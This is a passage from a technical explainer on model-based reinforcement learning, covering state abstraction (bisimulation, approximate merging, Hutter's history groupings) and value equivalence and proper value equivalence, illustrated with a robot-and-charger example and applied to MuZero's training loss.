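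MuZero also fails to meet the proof's conditions because its training compares rewards for only five steps. Suppose one state leads to A after five steps without reward, and another leads to B in the same way. The two states have the same rewards for five steps and the same value at each step, so no training target distinguishes them. If MuZero gives them the same latent state, a search that looks six actions ahead will rely on a reward prediction that training never checked from that starting point. The value targets do cover later rewards, so this can happen only when the later differences cancel out in the value, as they do for a reward of 9 now and a reward of 10 one step later.

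The restriction to sequences the agent has played matters more. The proof requires every action sequence, but a stored game contains rewards only for the actions the agent took. As the agent improves, it takes bad actions less often. If it took only the best action everywhere, two states that differed only in the results of a bad action could share a latent state. MuZero's objective would then be closer to the best-action-and-value criterion than to bisimulation. The loss therefore requires a finer or coarser abstraction depending on how widely the agent explores, as well as on the reward.

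Ni and colleagues also prove that a model with correct optimal values and correct self-prediction satisfies bisimulation. A model that merged A and B, for example, couldn't predict whether the next latent state would be C or the end of the game. The reward needs no separate target, because it equals the value of an action minus the discounted value of the next state. The fourth term in UniZero's loss is a self-prediction target, so in a deterministic environment it pushes the model towards the strictest of the five criteria.

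### Predicting reward and making decisions

Now suppose the robot earns an extra 0.01 for every step that it begins under a red light. The optimal values were 10 near the charger and 9 far from it. With the bonus there are four:

| Position | Red light | Blue light |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 10.055 | 10.045 |
| Far | 9.055 | 9.045 |

The coarsest abstraction that preserves these values exactly has four states instead of two, and so does the coarsest bisimulation. The colour is now relevant to reward, but not to any decision, because nothing the robot does affects the light. The robot should therefore behave exactly as before.

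MuZero's loss includes reward prediction, so it now slightly favours a model that represents the light's colour. A model that does not represent the colour will predict a bonus of 0.005 and be wrong by 0.005 each time, which adds only 0.000025 to the squared error. A network with limited capacity might well fail to represent the colour.

But the size of a reward is a poor guide to whether it matters for decisions. If the bonus were raised to 5, the robot should still do the same things, but ignoring the colour would now add 6.25 to the squared error in predicting the next reward, while ignoring the position would add only 0.25. A model that had room for only one of the two, and whose only task was to predict the next reward, should therefore keep the colour and drop the position, even though the position is all the robot needs to know. MuZero's policy target favours keeping the position,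 since the best action depends on it. Of the five criteria, only the best-action criterion ignores the bonus whatever its size, but it is also the only one that doesn't guarantee successful planning.

### Merging with a tolerance

A tolerance for error solves the problem of the small bonus. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, let two states merge if their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. They prove that the best policy in the merged model then loses at most

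$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

from any starting state. The proof has three steps. Averaging within groups introduces an error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, and these errors add up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in any action value. The planner can therefore prefer a worse action only if it is worse by at most twice that amount. Making such a mistake at every step multiplies the loss by at most another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

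With the bonus of 0.01, the action values under red and blue light differ by 0.01, while the value of staying put differs by at least 1.89 between the two positions. Any tolerance between those numbers gives the original two groups, and a slight change in the bonus doesn't alter the groups. The guarantee is weak, because at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it allows a loss of 2 when the real loss is zero. Abel and colleagues' bound for states with similar rewards and transitions is weaker still. For the robot's four states it is about 74, which is too large to be useful when the optimal values are only about 10.

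A tolerance doesn't help with the bonus of 5, because merging the two colours would require $\varepsilon = 5$, which would also permit grouping the states by colour alone. It also doesn't prevent ties like the one between states worth 10, 9.6 and 9.2. One remedy for these ties is to divide the scale of values into fixed intervals and merge two states if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval. Abel lists this rule among those for which, if A can merge with B and B with C, then A can merge with C, so it has a unique coarsest grouping. But an edge between intervals can still separate states with nearly equal values. With intervals of 0.05, an edge at 10.05 would separate the robot's two near states again, although they differ by only 0.01.

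Another approach is to measure how different two states are without deciding yet whether to merge them. Ferns and colleagues introduced bisimulation metrics for this purpose in 2004. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives a version that compares pairs of states and actions. For states alone, the distance is

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[\, |r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(p(\cdot|s,a),\, p(\cdot|t,a)\big) \Big]$$

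The first term compares immediate rewards. The second uses $W_d$, the Wasserstein distance, to compare where the action leads. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The distance between states is measured by $d$, so $d$ appears on both sides of the equation. A program can compute $d$ by setting it to zero for every pair of states and applying the equation repeatedly, as in value iteration. Two states are at distance zero exactly when the coarsest bisimulation merges them.

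In the robot's world with the small bonus, near-red and near-blue are 0.01 apart, because their rewards differ by 0.01 and they lead to the same places. Near and far under the same light are 10 apart. As the bonus shrinks to zero, so does the distance between the colours. The metric therefore changes continuously, whereas the exact grouping jumped from two states to four when the bonus was added. The distance between two states is never less than the difference in their optimal values, but it can be far larger. A and B have the same optimal value but are $9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 18$ apart. Some deep learning methods train encoders to approximate such distances, partly so that the encoders ignore distractors.

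An agent that wants a small number of groups still has to choose a cut-off, and the best choice depends on how much it has learned. As Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) explain, finer abstractions can represent the environment more accurately, but an agent can estimate a coarser one more reliably from limited data. Rosas offers a rule for moving between them. The error in the agent's values is at most

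$$\frac{\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}$$

where the learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures what the simplification itself can cost. The agent should start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error becomes the smaller of the two. In tests on small problems, Rosas found that agents could do nearly as well as possible with heavily compressed states and actions. Under this rule the right level of detail changes during training even though the reward stays the same.

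### Groups that are not Markov

Bisimulation's groups are Markov, as the original states are, so remembering earlier steps doesn't help to predict what comes next. The looser criteria don't guarantee this. In the group containing A and B, for example, an agent that remembers how it got there may know which of the two states it is in, and so whether it is about to receive a reward of 9.

Hutter proved that planning doesn't need this property. His result groups histories instead of states and applies to any environment, including one where the next observation depends on the whole history. If histories in the same group have optimal action values within $\varepsilon$ of each other, averaging over each group with any weights gives an ordinary MDP whose best policy loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the real environment. Abel and colleagues later gave the same bound for MDPs. In Hutter's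 example, with a discount factor of 0.9, one state gives no reward and always leads to the better of two groups. Another gives a reward of 0.24 and leads to either group with equal probability. Both have a value of 4.74, so they can be merged even though their transition probabilities differ greatly.

Hutter also proved a weaker result for merging histories that have the same best action and nearly the same optimal value. It bounds the error in the merged model's values. The merged model's policy is optimal when the histories' optimal values are exactly equal, but Hutter left open whether it is always nearly optimal when they are only nearly equal.

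These results allow very coarse abstractions. With rewards between 0 and 1, a model whose policy loses at most $\varepsilon'$ never needs more than

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}$$

states. For two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1, that is nine million. The number is large, but it doesn't depend on the environment, which could have infinitely many possible histories. It does grow very quickly with the number of actions. For Atari's 18 actions it is about $4 \times 10^{62}$.

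All these criteria compare actions by name, so they can miss a similarity. In walking, as Rosas points out, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg at one moment and the left leg at the next. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends Hutter's approach to group states and actions together, and these groupings can be even coarser.

One problem, which Hutter acknowledges, is that the grouping depends on the optimal action values, and an agent that already knew them wouldn't need a model. Walsh and colleagues propose working out the grouping on a large sample of problems and reusing it on new ones from the same distribution. Hutter suggests searching through candidate groupings without requiring them to be Markov.

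Such a search can't evaluate a grouping from the merged model alone. If the robot merges all four of its original states, the model has a consistent solution in which everything is worth 5, and nothing in it shows that the robot could do better. Hutter's procedure therefore compares each grouping with a finer one, and prefers the coarser one only if both give the same optimal action values and policy.

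## Value equivalence: when two models are the same for planning

The five criteria for merging states compare states. An agent that has to learn its model also needs a way to compare models, because its capacity is limited and it must know which errors it can tolerate. Grimm and colleagues propose treating two models as the same if every Bellman update the planner will perform gives the same result with either model.

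### The definition

A model $m$ consists of a reward function and transition probabilities, and it has a Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ for each policy. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies, and let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of functions that assign a number to each state. Two models, $m$ and $\tilde m$, count as value equivalent for these two sets if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

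The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ represent the intermediate value estimates that a planner puts into the operator. They need not be the true values of any policy.

A model of the robot's world might be correct except that its light turns red after every step. This model and the true one give identical updates for the function that is 10 near the charger and 9 far from it, but different updates for a function that is 1 under a red light and 0 under a blue one. With the second function, for a robot that stays near the charger, the true update is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.45$, and the wrong model gives $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$. The choice of policies matters too. A model that predicts the results of staying correctly but those of switching incorrectly is equivalent to the environment for the policy "always stay", but not for "always switch". So whether a model is good enough depends on what the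 planner will do with it.

State abstraction fits into this scheme. For any grouping of states, $\mathcal{V}$ can be the set of functions that are 1 on one group and 0 everywhere else. A model with the right rewards and the right updates for these functions also has the right chance of reaching each group, which is what bisimulation compares. But value equivalence doesn't require the agent to merge states, so it also applies to models that simplify the world in other ways.

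### More policies and functions leave fewer models

Adding a policy to $\Pi$ or a function to $\mathcal{V}$ can only rule models out. The true model always remains, since it is equivalent to itself whatever the sets contain. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, it is the only model left.

We can see why by starting with the function that is zero everywhere. Its update returns only the reward, so an equivalent model must have the right rewards. Next, we take a function that is 1 in a single state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere. For a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the update at $s$ is $r(s,a) + \gamma\, p(s'|s,a)$. Since the rewards already match, the model must also have the right probability of reaching $s'$. Repeating this for every $s$, $a$ and $s'$ recovers the whole model.

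If an agent can't represent the true model, no model it can represent will be equivalent on everything. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) considers agents so limited that they may be unable to represent any exactly equivalent model, even when equivalence is required on less. In its example, an agent acts in many small worlds at once, and the $n$th world pays at most $1/n$ per step. An agent that aims for the exact model will try to learn all of them, although the later ones add almost nothing to its reward. The paper's algorithm instead looks for a simplified model that keeps as little information about the environment as possible while holding the errors in the Bellman updates below a chosen threshold.

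We don't have to check every policy and function separately. In each state, a policy is a mixture of actions, so a model that is right for "always stay" and "always switch" is right for every policy the robot could follow. In general, checking one policy per action is enough. Similarly, Grimm and colleagues show that a model that is right for some functions is right for all their weighted sums, so checking $|S|$ well-chosen functions is enough to cover every function.

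They state this second result for models in general, but it holds only if the model's rewards are correct or the weights add up to 1. Suppose a model predicts that the robot gets a reward of 1.9 for staying near the charger but ends up far from it. With the optimal values, the model's update is $1.9 + 0.9 \times 9 = 10$, which is correct because the two errors cancel. With those values doubled, the model's update is $1.9 + 0.9 \times 18 = 18.1$, but the true update is 19.

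### How many numbers stay free

With the rewards taken as given, Grimm and colleagues ask how quickly the set of equivalent models shrinks. For $m$ policies and $k$ functions, they bound its dimension, which is roughly the count of transition numbers that can still vary, by

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big).$$

The bound applies when no function is a weighted sum of the others, and no policy is a weighted sum of the others in any state.

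The numbers of policies and functions multiply because the model must get every pair right. For each state, the transition probabilities form a table with a row for each action and a column for each next state, so it has $|S||A|$ entries. A policy mixes the rows and a function takes a weighted sum of the columns, so each pair produces one number that the model must match. This gives $mk$ equations for each state. If the policies cover both of the robot's actions, each new function adds two equations per state. With only one policy, each new function adds one equation, and no number of functions can determine what the other action does.

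The robot's four-state model has 24 free transition numbers, three for each of its eight combinations of state and action. Requiring the model to match the optimal value function under "always stay" and "always switch" reduces the three to one. When a combination brings the robot to the charger, the true expected next value is 10. No state has a higher value, so the model can match that average only by giving all the probability to the two near states. The one remaining free number is how it divides that probability between near-red and near-blue. The same reasoning applies to combinations that take the robot away, because 9 is the lowest value.

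That leaves eight free numbers, each the chance that the light will be red after a given state and action. Adding the function that is 1 for red and 0 for blue fixes all eight at 0.5, so only the true model remains.

The bound is much looser than this, giving 24 for one function and 16 for two. It doesn't account for probabilities adding up to 1 or being non-negative, and non-negativity accounted for half of the reduction above. If each of the robot's actions had the opposite effect one time in ten, the optimal values would still depend only on position, but matching them would only fix the chance of being near the charger at 0.9 or 0.1. The model could then have separate colour probabilities for each position.

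| Functions matched under both policies | Bound | Free numbers if actions always work | Free numbers if actions fail one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Optimal values | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Optimal values, colour | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Optimal values, colour, "near and red" | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can plan perfectly with any model that gives the right update for $v^*$ under every action. In that case $v^*$ also satisfies the model's own optimality equation, which has only one solution, so the model and the environment share their optimal values and best actions. The equivalent models include one where the light is always red, one where it alternates, and one where the robot changes the colour by moving. All three are wrong about the light, but the robot would lose no reward by planning with any of them, at least until it gets a task that involves the light.

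Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, because an engineer can pick whichever equivalent model is simplest or easiest to learn. The two-position model amounts to leaving all eight numbers blank. But the value equations, like MuZero's loss, don't favour it over the other equivalent models.

### How maximum likelihood can miss an equivalent model

The usual way to learn a model is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the highest probability to the transitions the agent has observed. In *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) called this "an overkill" because it ignores the decision problem. Their alternative, value-aware model learning, trains a model with a loss that penalises errors in the expected value of the next state. This is an earlier form of the idea behind value equivalence, which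 Grimm and colleagues later used to describe the whole set of models that such a loss should not penalise.

An agent with unlimited capacity and enough data has little reason to prefer either method, because maximum likelihood will find the true model, which is equivalent for every purpose. The choice matters when the agent can't represent the true model. Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state example. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it arrives in state 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so the agent should choose the action that most often keeps it in state 1. The table gives the chances of going from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3.

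| Model | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

For each action, the agent's models can adjust only the probability of moving to state 2, and must split the rest equally between states 1 and 3. Maximum likelihood sets that probability to its true value. For action $a$, this makes the modeled probability of staying in state 1 only 0.3, so the agent picks $b$. Training for value equivalence on the function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere instead brings the probability of staying in state 1 as close to its true value of 0.6 as the models allow, and the agent correctly picks $a$. In the real environment, $a$ earns about 0.71 per step and $b$ about 0.63.

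No exactly equivalent model exists in that case. One exists if the true chances for $a$ are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, since the model in the bottom row then has the right chance of staying in state 1. State 2 is as common as before, so maximum likelihood still produces the same wrong model, and the agent still picks $b$.

The better model has the worst possible likelihood because it gives no probability to state 2, which the agent reaches 40% of the time after action $a$. This does no harm because states 2 and 3 lead to the same place and bring the same reward. Bisimulation would group them together, and if the agent merged them first, maximum likelihood would get the 0.6 exactly. The example is therefore a stronger argument against fitting irrelevant distinctions with a very restricted model than against likelihood in general.

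In *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, Farahmand (2018) bounds the error in the expected next value using KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and modelled distributions, which maximum likelihood minimises when data are plentiful. The error is at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ times the largest value, so a very good likelihood guarantees good value predictions. But the bound can be loose. For action $a$ in the table and the function used above, it is 0.91 for the maximum-likelihood model, while the actual error is 0.3. In Farahmand's extreme case, the planner uses only functions that are constant across all states, so every model predicts the next value perfectly, however poor its likelihood.

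### The experiments

Grimm and colleagues compared the two ways of training in three small environments. In Four Rooms, the agent crosses a grid of 68 states to reach a corner, and one move in ten goes in an unintended direction. In Catch, which has 250 states, it slides a paddle to meet a falling ball. In Cart-Pole, it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and the state is five continuous numbers.

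In each case, the agent collected a million transitions by acting at random. It learned the rewards in the same way for both methods and learned the transitions either by maximum likelihood or by value equivalence. A planner then used each model to produce a policy, and the researchers measured how well that policy did in the real environment. (For cart-pole, the conventional method was to predict the next state with the smallest squared error.)

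They limited the models' capacity by restricting the rank of the transition tables. In a table of rank $k$, every transition passes through one of $k$ intermediate groups. The table can be split into the probabilities of going from each state to each group and from each group to each next state. With a small $k$, the model can't keep all of catch's 250 states distinct. In cart-pole, where the model was a neural network, they limited the rank of its layers instead.

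The first set of tests used the true value functions of randomly generated policies as $\mathcal{V}$ for four rooms and catch. The models trained for value equivalence led to better policies in every setting, and their advantage was greatest when the models were most restricted. The second set used functions that the agent could represent. In the two small environments, these were indicators for clusters of similar states. In cart-pole, they were five randomly initialised neural networks, which the researchers replaced at every training step. Value equivalence again did better overall, sometimes by a wide margin. The researchers ran each comparison 30 times.

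The first set of tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers computed the true value functions from the real environment. This gave one method information that the other lacked and that a learning agent wouldn't have. The tests show how much a good choice of functions helps, but not how to find one. The second set is fairer because clusters and random networks don't require that information. But in both sets, the agent started from a ready-made description of the state. Grimm and colleagues left open whether training for value equivalence could also teach an agent which features of its observations to represent, which MuZero has to learn from screen images.

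### Can the agent know in advance what planning will need?

The theory assumes that someone can name the relevant policies and functions before the model exists. Naming the policies is easy when there are few actions, since one policy per action covers them all. Naming the functions is harder, because the obvious choice for the robot was $v^*$ and, as with Hutter's groupings, the agent doesn't know the optimal values in advance. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies this as the main problem with value-aware losses.

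Farahmand and colleagues' original answer was to guard against the worst case. They chose a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions broad enough to include whatever the planner might use, and minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\,\sup_{v \in \mathcal{F}} \Big|\sum_{s'} \big(p(s'|s,a) - \tilde p(s'|s,a)\big)\, v(s')\Big|^2\right].$$

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the supremum makes the penalty for each state and action depend on the worst error the model could cause.

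The result depends heavily on $\mathcal{F}$. A common choice is the set of functions that change by no more than the distance between states. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) proved that minimising the loss is then the same as minimising the Wasserstein distance between the true and the predicted next states. Suppose an engineer sets the distance between red and blue equal to the distance between near and far. A model that always predicts a red light then has the same loss as one that misplaces the robot half the time, so the light is again worth modelling. If the engineer used the bisimulation metric instead, the two colours would be at distance zero and the model could ignore the light. But computing that metric requires the transition probabilities that the agent is trying to learn.

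Farahmand's 2018 method fits the model to the planner's current value estimate instead of the worst case. This is possible because each sweep of value iteration applies the model only to that estimate. The agent fits the model, performs one sweep, and then fits the model again to the new estimate. Farahmand proves that, with high probability, the error of each fit is at most the smallest error that any model in the class could achieve on the current estimate, plus a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

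In the robot's case, this removes the circularity. The first guess is the reward itself, which is 1 near the charger and 0 far from it. A model that correctly predicts the average reward after every action also gives the correct probability of being near the charger. All later guesses also depend only on position, so the first model stays correct throughout planning. In larger problems, the guesses change more as planning proceeds. If a key opens a door to a reward fifty steps away, the early guesses are zero all around the key, and the model can ignore the key until value has spread back that far.

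Grimm and colleagues give two replies, the first of which relies on structure in the problem. Suppose applying a Bellman update to any function in some set always gives another function in the set. A planner that starts inside the set never leaves it, so a model that is right for the functions in the set leads to the same solution as the true model. In the three-state example, the functions that treat states 2 and 3 alike form such a set.

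Grimm and colleagues state the result for a set that is closed under the update for every policy. The robot's position-only functions do not meet this condition. A policy that stays under a red light and switches under a blue one turns the optimal values into 10 for near-red and 9.1 for near-blue, so the result depends on the colour. Their proof needs closure only under the update that takes the best action, and the position-only functions meet that weaker condition. A harder problem is that an agent can recognise the closed set only if it already knows that the light affects neither reward nor movement, which is most of what a good abstraction should let it learn. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that the set is not generally available beforehand, but they expect that a model learned alongside planning will come to specialise in it, much as Farahmand's method does for the robot.

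The second reply relies on the agent's limits. If an agent can represent only certain value functions, a model that is right for those functions is as good for that agent as any other model. When the value functions are weighted sums of fixed features, the features can serve as $\mathcal{V}$, so choosing $\mathcal{V}$ requires no knowledge of the environment.

This is a practical recipe, but what the model keeps depends on the features. If a robot's only feature is the colour of the light, an equivalent model must predict the light correctly but may put the robot anywhere, which leaves 16 free numbers, all about position. The robot would plan badly with this model, although no worse than with the true one, because the robot can't represent the values that matter. A large neural network, by contrast, can represent almost any function of the state, and a model that is right for all of those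 functions must contain nearly the whole true model. The reply works best for an agent with few, well-chosen features.

MuZero and its four predecessors don't fix their sets of policies and functions in advance. Grimm and colleagues interpret each system as enforcing value equivalence for policies and functions that arise during its training. For MuZero, the policies are the sequences of actions the agent has played, and the functions include the components of its value and policy predictions. Grimm and colleagues conjecture that MuZero performs best of the five because it is the only one with many policies and many functions, but they didn't test this. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, cautions, citing later work, that the losses these systems minimise on sampled data don't always favour a correct model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper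 Value Equivalence*, still treat the choice of the smallest sufficient sets as a fundamental question. They simplify it by allowing only true value functions, which leaves only the policies to choose.

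## Proper value equivalence: why several models can be good enough

Choosing the functions is the hard part of value equivalence. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm et al.) removes the need to choose them by comparing models over many steps of planning instead of one.

### From one step to the whole future

A model is order-$k$ value equivalent to the environment if applying its Bellman operator $k$ times gives the right result:

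$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v = \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

The original definition is the case $k = 1$. For larger $k$, the model can be wrong about single steps as long as its result after $k$ steps is right.

Suppose the robot switches place at every step. Over two steps it collects a discounted reward of 1 if it starts near the charger and 0.9 if it starts far away, and it ends up where it began. A model in which the robot never moves gives the same two-step results if the robot earns 0.526 per step near the charger and 0.474 per step far from it, since $0.526 \times 1.9 = 1$ and $0.474 \times 1.9 = 0.9$. For this policy, the model gets every two-step update right even though it predicts the wrong reward and next state at every step. Grimm and colleagues build such examples from rings of states of any length.

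If updating a function in $\mathcal{V}$ always gives another function in $\mathcal{V}$, a model that is right over two steps is also right over four, six and so on, because chaining its two-step updates gives the longer ones. Multiplying the order by a whole number can therefore add acceptable models but never remove any. However, a model that is right over two steps may be wrong over three. For example, starting near the charger, the switching robot collects 1.81 in three steps, while the model predicts 1.43.

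As $k$ grows, the result approaches the policy's value function, whatever function the planner started from. In the limit, the condition is

$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi,$$

where $\tilde{v}_\pi$ is the value of $\pi$ in the model. This is proper value equivalence. The model in which the robot never moves satisfies it for the switching policy, since both give 5.26 near the charger and 4.74 far from it. Grimm and colleagues also show that one update per policy is enough to check the condition: a model gives $\pi$ its true value function exactly when $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v_\pi = v_\pi$.

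### Why planning still works

If a model gives every policy its true value, it also ranks the policies correctly, so the best policy in the model is the best policy in the environment. Such a model is therefore good enough for planning, whether or not it is right about anything else.

As before, state B gives no reward and leads to state C, where the agent gets 10 and the game ends. Suppose an agent at a junction can go to B or take a reward of 5 and stop. A model in which B gives a reward of 9 and ends the game at once gives every policy its true value. The model is wrong about when the reward arrives and whether the agent reaches C, but an agent that plans with it makes the same choice at the junction. The order-one condition, applied to all policies and all functions, would rule this model out.

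For each state and action, a model has $|S|$ unknown numbers, namely a reward and $|S|-1$ free probabilities. Since the model must give the correct value for every policy, each policy that takes that action in that state supplies one equation. Several models can satisfy these equations only if fewer than $|S|$ of them are independent. That happens in the junction example, because C is worth 10 under every policy.

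Grimm and colleagues trained 120 randomly initialised models at each of several orders on a grid of 104 squares. The trained models varied more at higher orders. One properly value-equivalent model let the agent move diagonally, which the grid doesn't allow, but its errors cancelled out in the values. However, the grid has far more policies than unknowns, so the true model may be the only exact solution. Some of the variety may reflect that training stopped after 500,000 updates.

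### Why deterministic policies are enough

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. There is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, so a model is good enough for optimal planning if it gives the correct value for every deterministic policy. More models can meet this condition than can give the correct value for every policy.

Suppose a robot in a hall can go left, to a room worth 10, or right. In reality, going right leaves it in the hall. In the model, going right takes it to a side room whose only door leads back to the hall. A robot that always goes left gets a value of 9 in both cases, and one that always goes right gets 0 in both. The values differ only if the robot chooses at random. If it tosses a coin each time, it gets 8.2 in reality and 7.6 in the model. When Grimm and colleagues restricted the rank of the transition tables on their grid, training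 on deterministic policies led to better plans than training on random ones, as one would expect if an acceptable model is easier to find when more models are acceptable.

They argue that the set of deterministic policies can't safely be any smaller. If one is left out, it may be the only optimal policy, and the model could then undervalue it. This argument concerns what can be guaranteed without knowing the environment, and far fewer policies may be enough in a particular environment. Covering every deterministic policy is also impractical, since the grid has about $4 \times 10^{62}$ of them, though the robot with the charger has only 16.

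### When a model may ignore the light

Grimm and colleagues also argue that proper value equivalence lets a model ignore irrelevant features, such as the background of an image. Their theorem splits the state into two parts, $x$ and $y$, and assumes that $y$ does not affect the value of any policy in $\Pi$. Order-one equivalence for all functions would then exclude some models that are properly value-equivalent. The proof constructs such models by moving $y$ to a fixed setting after every step. In the robot's world, the light always turns red in one such model and always turns blue in another.

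The light affects neither the reward nor the robot's movements, but a policy can depend on it. For example, a policy might have the robot switch place when the light is red and stay when it is blue. Near the charger, this policy's value is 5.05 under a red light, because the robot is about to leave, and 5.95 under a blue one. The model in which the light always turns red gives 5.26 and 5.74. To evaluate this policy correctly, a model has to predict the light correctly.

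Four of the robot's deterministic policies ignore the light: always stay, always switch, go to the charger, and go away from it. A model that values these four correctly must have the right rewards and positions, but the same eight colour probabilities remain free as when it only had to match the optimal values. If the model must also correctly value policies that use the light, those probabilities are no longer free.

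| Policies the model must value correctly | Free numbers left |
|---|---|
| The four that ignore the light | 8 |
| Those four and "switch on red, stay on blue" | 4 |
| Those five and "stay on red, switch on blue" | 0 |

Six policies are therefore enough to rule out every model except the true one, which includes the light. In this world, the fifteen policies other than the optimal one are also enough to determine the model.

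The theorem is of little use if $\Pi$ contains every policy. Its assumption that no policy's value depends on $y$ then holds only when no choice of action affects value anywhere, so there is nothing to plan. If changing the action in one state, $(x, y_1)$, raised that state's value, the value of $(x, y_2)$ could rise only through later visits to $(x, y_1)$, and discounting would make that rise smaller. The two states would then have different values, which contradicts the assumption.

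Ignoring the light therefore requires leaving out of $\Pi$ the policies that depend on it. The all-policies criterion for merging states already has this restriction, because it covers only policies that act the same way in merged states. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes properly value-equivalent models as abstractions of this kind, but in the robot example that description fits only if $\Pi$ is restricted in the same way. That requires knowing in advance that the light is irrelevant, which is the same circularity that arises with closed sets of functions.

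For a learning agent, the set of policies also changes over time. An untrained network will probably respond to the light in some arbitrary way, so at first the model has to track the light to value the agent's own behaviour. Once the robot has learned to go straight to the charger, the model no longer needs to do this. If the latent state has lost the colour, the agent can't follow a policy that uses it, so the model never has to evaluate one. If the latent state has kept the colour, the agent can still follow such policies, and the model has to track the light to evaluate them correctly. Both arrangements are stable, and a robot that already behaves optimally gets the same reward with either.

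### What MuZero's loss guarantees

Rawat calls proper value equivalence the version of the theory closest to MuZero's training objective. The evidence is a bound that Grimm and colleagues prove for a simplified loss:

$$\ell(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\big(V_{t+k} - v(z_t^k)\big)^2 + \big(r_{t+k} - \tilde{r}(z_t^k)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $z_t^k$ is the latent state after $k$ imagined steps, $v$ and $\tilde{r}$ are the predicted value and reward, $r$ is the real reward, and $V$ is MuZero's $n$-step value target. If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, then for some constant $C$

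$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(S_t)\right] \;\geq\; \big\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \big\rVert^2.$$

The right-hand side measures how far the model is from giving $\pi$ its true value function, averaged over the states $\pi$ visits.

The first step of the proof is that an average squared error is at least as large as the square of the average error. A small loss therefore means that, on average, the predicted rewards and the value predicted $K$ steps ahead are nearly right, and the value estimate nearly matches its own $n$-step target. Such an estimate must be close to $v_\pi$, because only $v_\pi$ matches its target exactly. Adding up the remaining errors gives the bound.

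It rests on several assumptions:

- The loss uses squared errors and has no policy term. MuZero treats value and reward prediction as classification and also trains a policy.
- The search's value estimate equals the network's own estimate.
- All the data come from one policy, in proportion to how often it visits each state. MuZero usually trains on stored games from many earlier policies.
- The same value function applies to latent states and to real ones, as if the model ran on the environment's own states.
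- The largest error in the value estimate, in any state, is less than $g$ times the typical error in the states that $\pi$ visits.

The last assumption, which Grimm and colleagues call modest, fails if the policy never visits some state, because the error there could be anything and no finite $g$ exists. For four states visited equally often, $g$ needs to be about 2. If the policy visits one state only once in a million steps, $g$ can need to be about 1,000. The constant $C$ depends on $g$, and with MuZero's Atari settings ($\gamma = 0.997$, $K = 5$, $n = 10$) it is at least about 4,800. The bound therefore guarantees perfect values for a perfect fit, but it is too loose to be much use for an imperfect one. A perfect fit is also impossible when rewards or transitions are random. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment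 Models*, prove that losses of this type can then favour a wrong model if the model itself is stochastic.

Even a perfect fit guarantees the right values for only one policy. This condition is weak on its own, because every environment has a model that meets it even though the state never changes. For the robot's optimal policy, that model gives a reward of 1 per step near the charger and 0.9 per step far from it, which produces the correct values of 10 and 9. MuZero's loss would penalise this model, because the real reward for a step that begins far from the charger is 0. MuZero's training therefore imposes a stricter condition than proper value equivalence for its current policy. But the guarantee of optimal planning requires the right values for every deterministic policy, which the bound doesn't ensure. He and colleagues therefore expected MuZero's model to be unreliable for policies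 that the agent had never carried out.

### Training on past policies

Grimm and colleagues could not train MuZero on every deterministic policy, so they trained it on its own past policies as well as the current one. Their version periodically saves the parts of the network that compute the policy and the value, and keeps the last 128 copies. An extra loss trains the model to predict the value of each saved policy. Because the rewards come from games played by the current policy, the program reweights them to estimate what an older policy would have earned.

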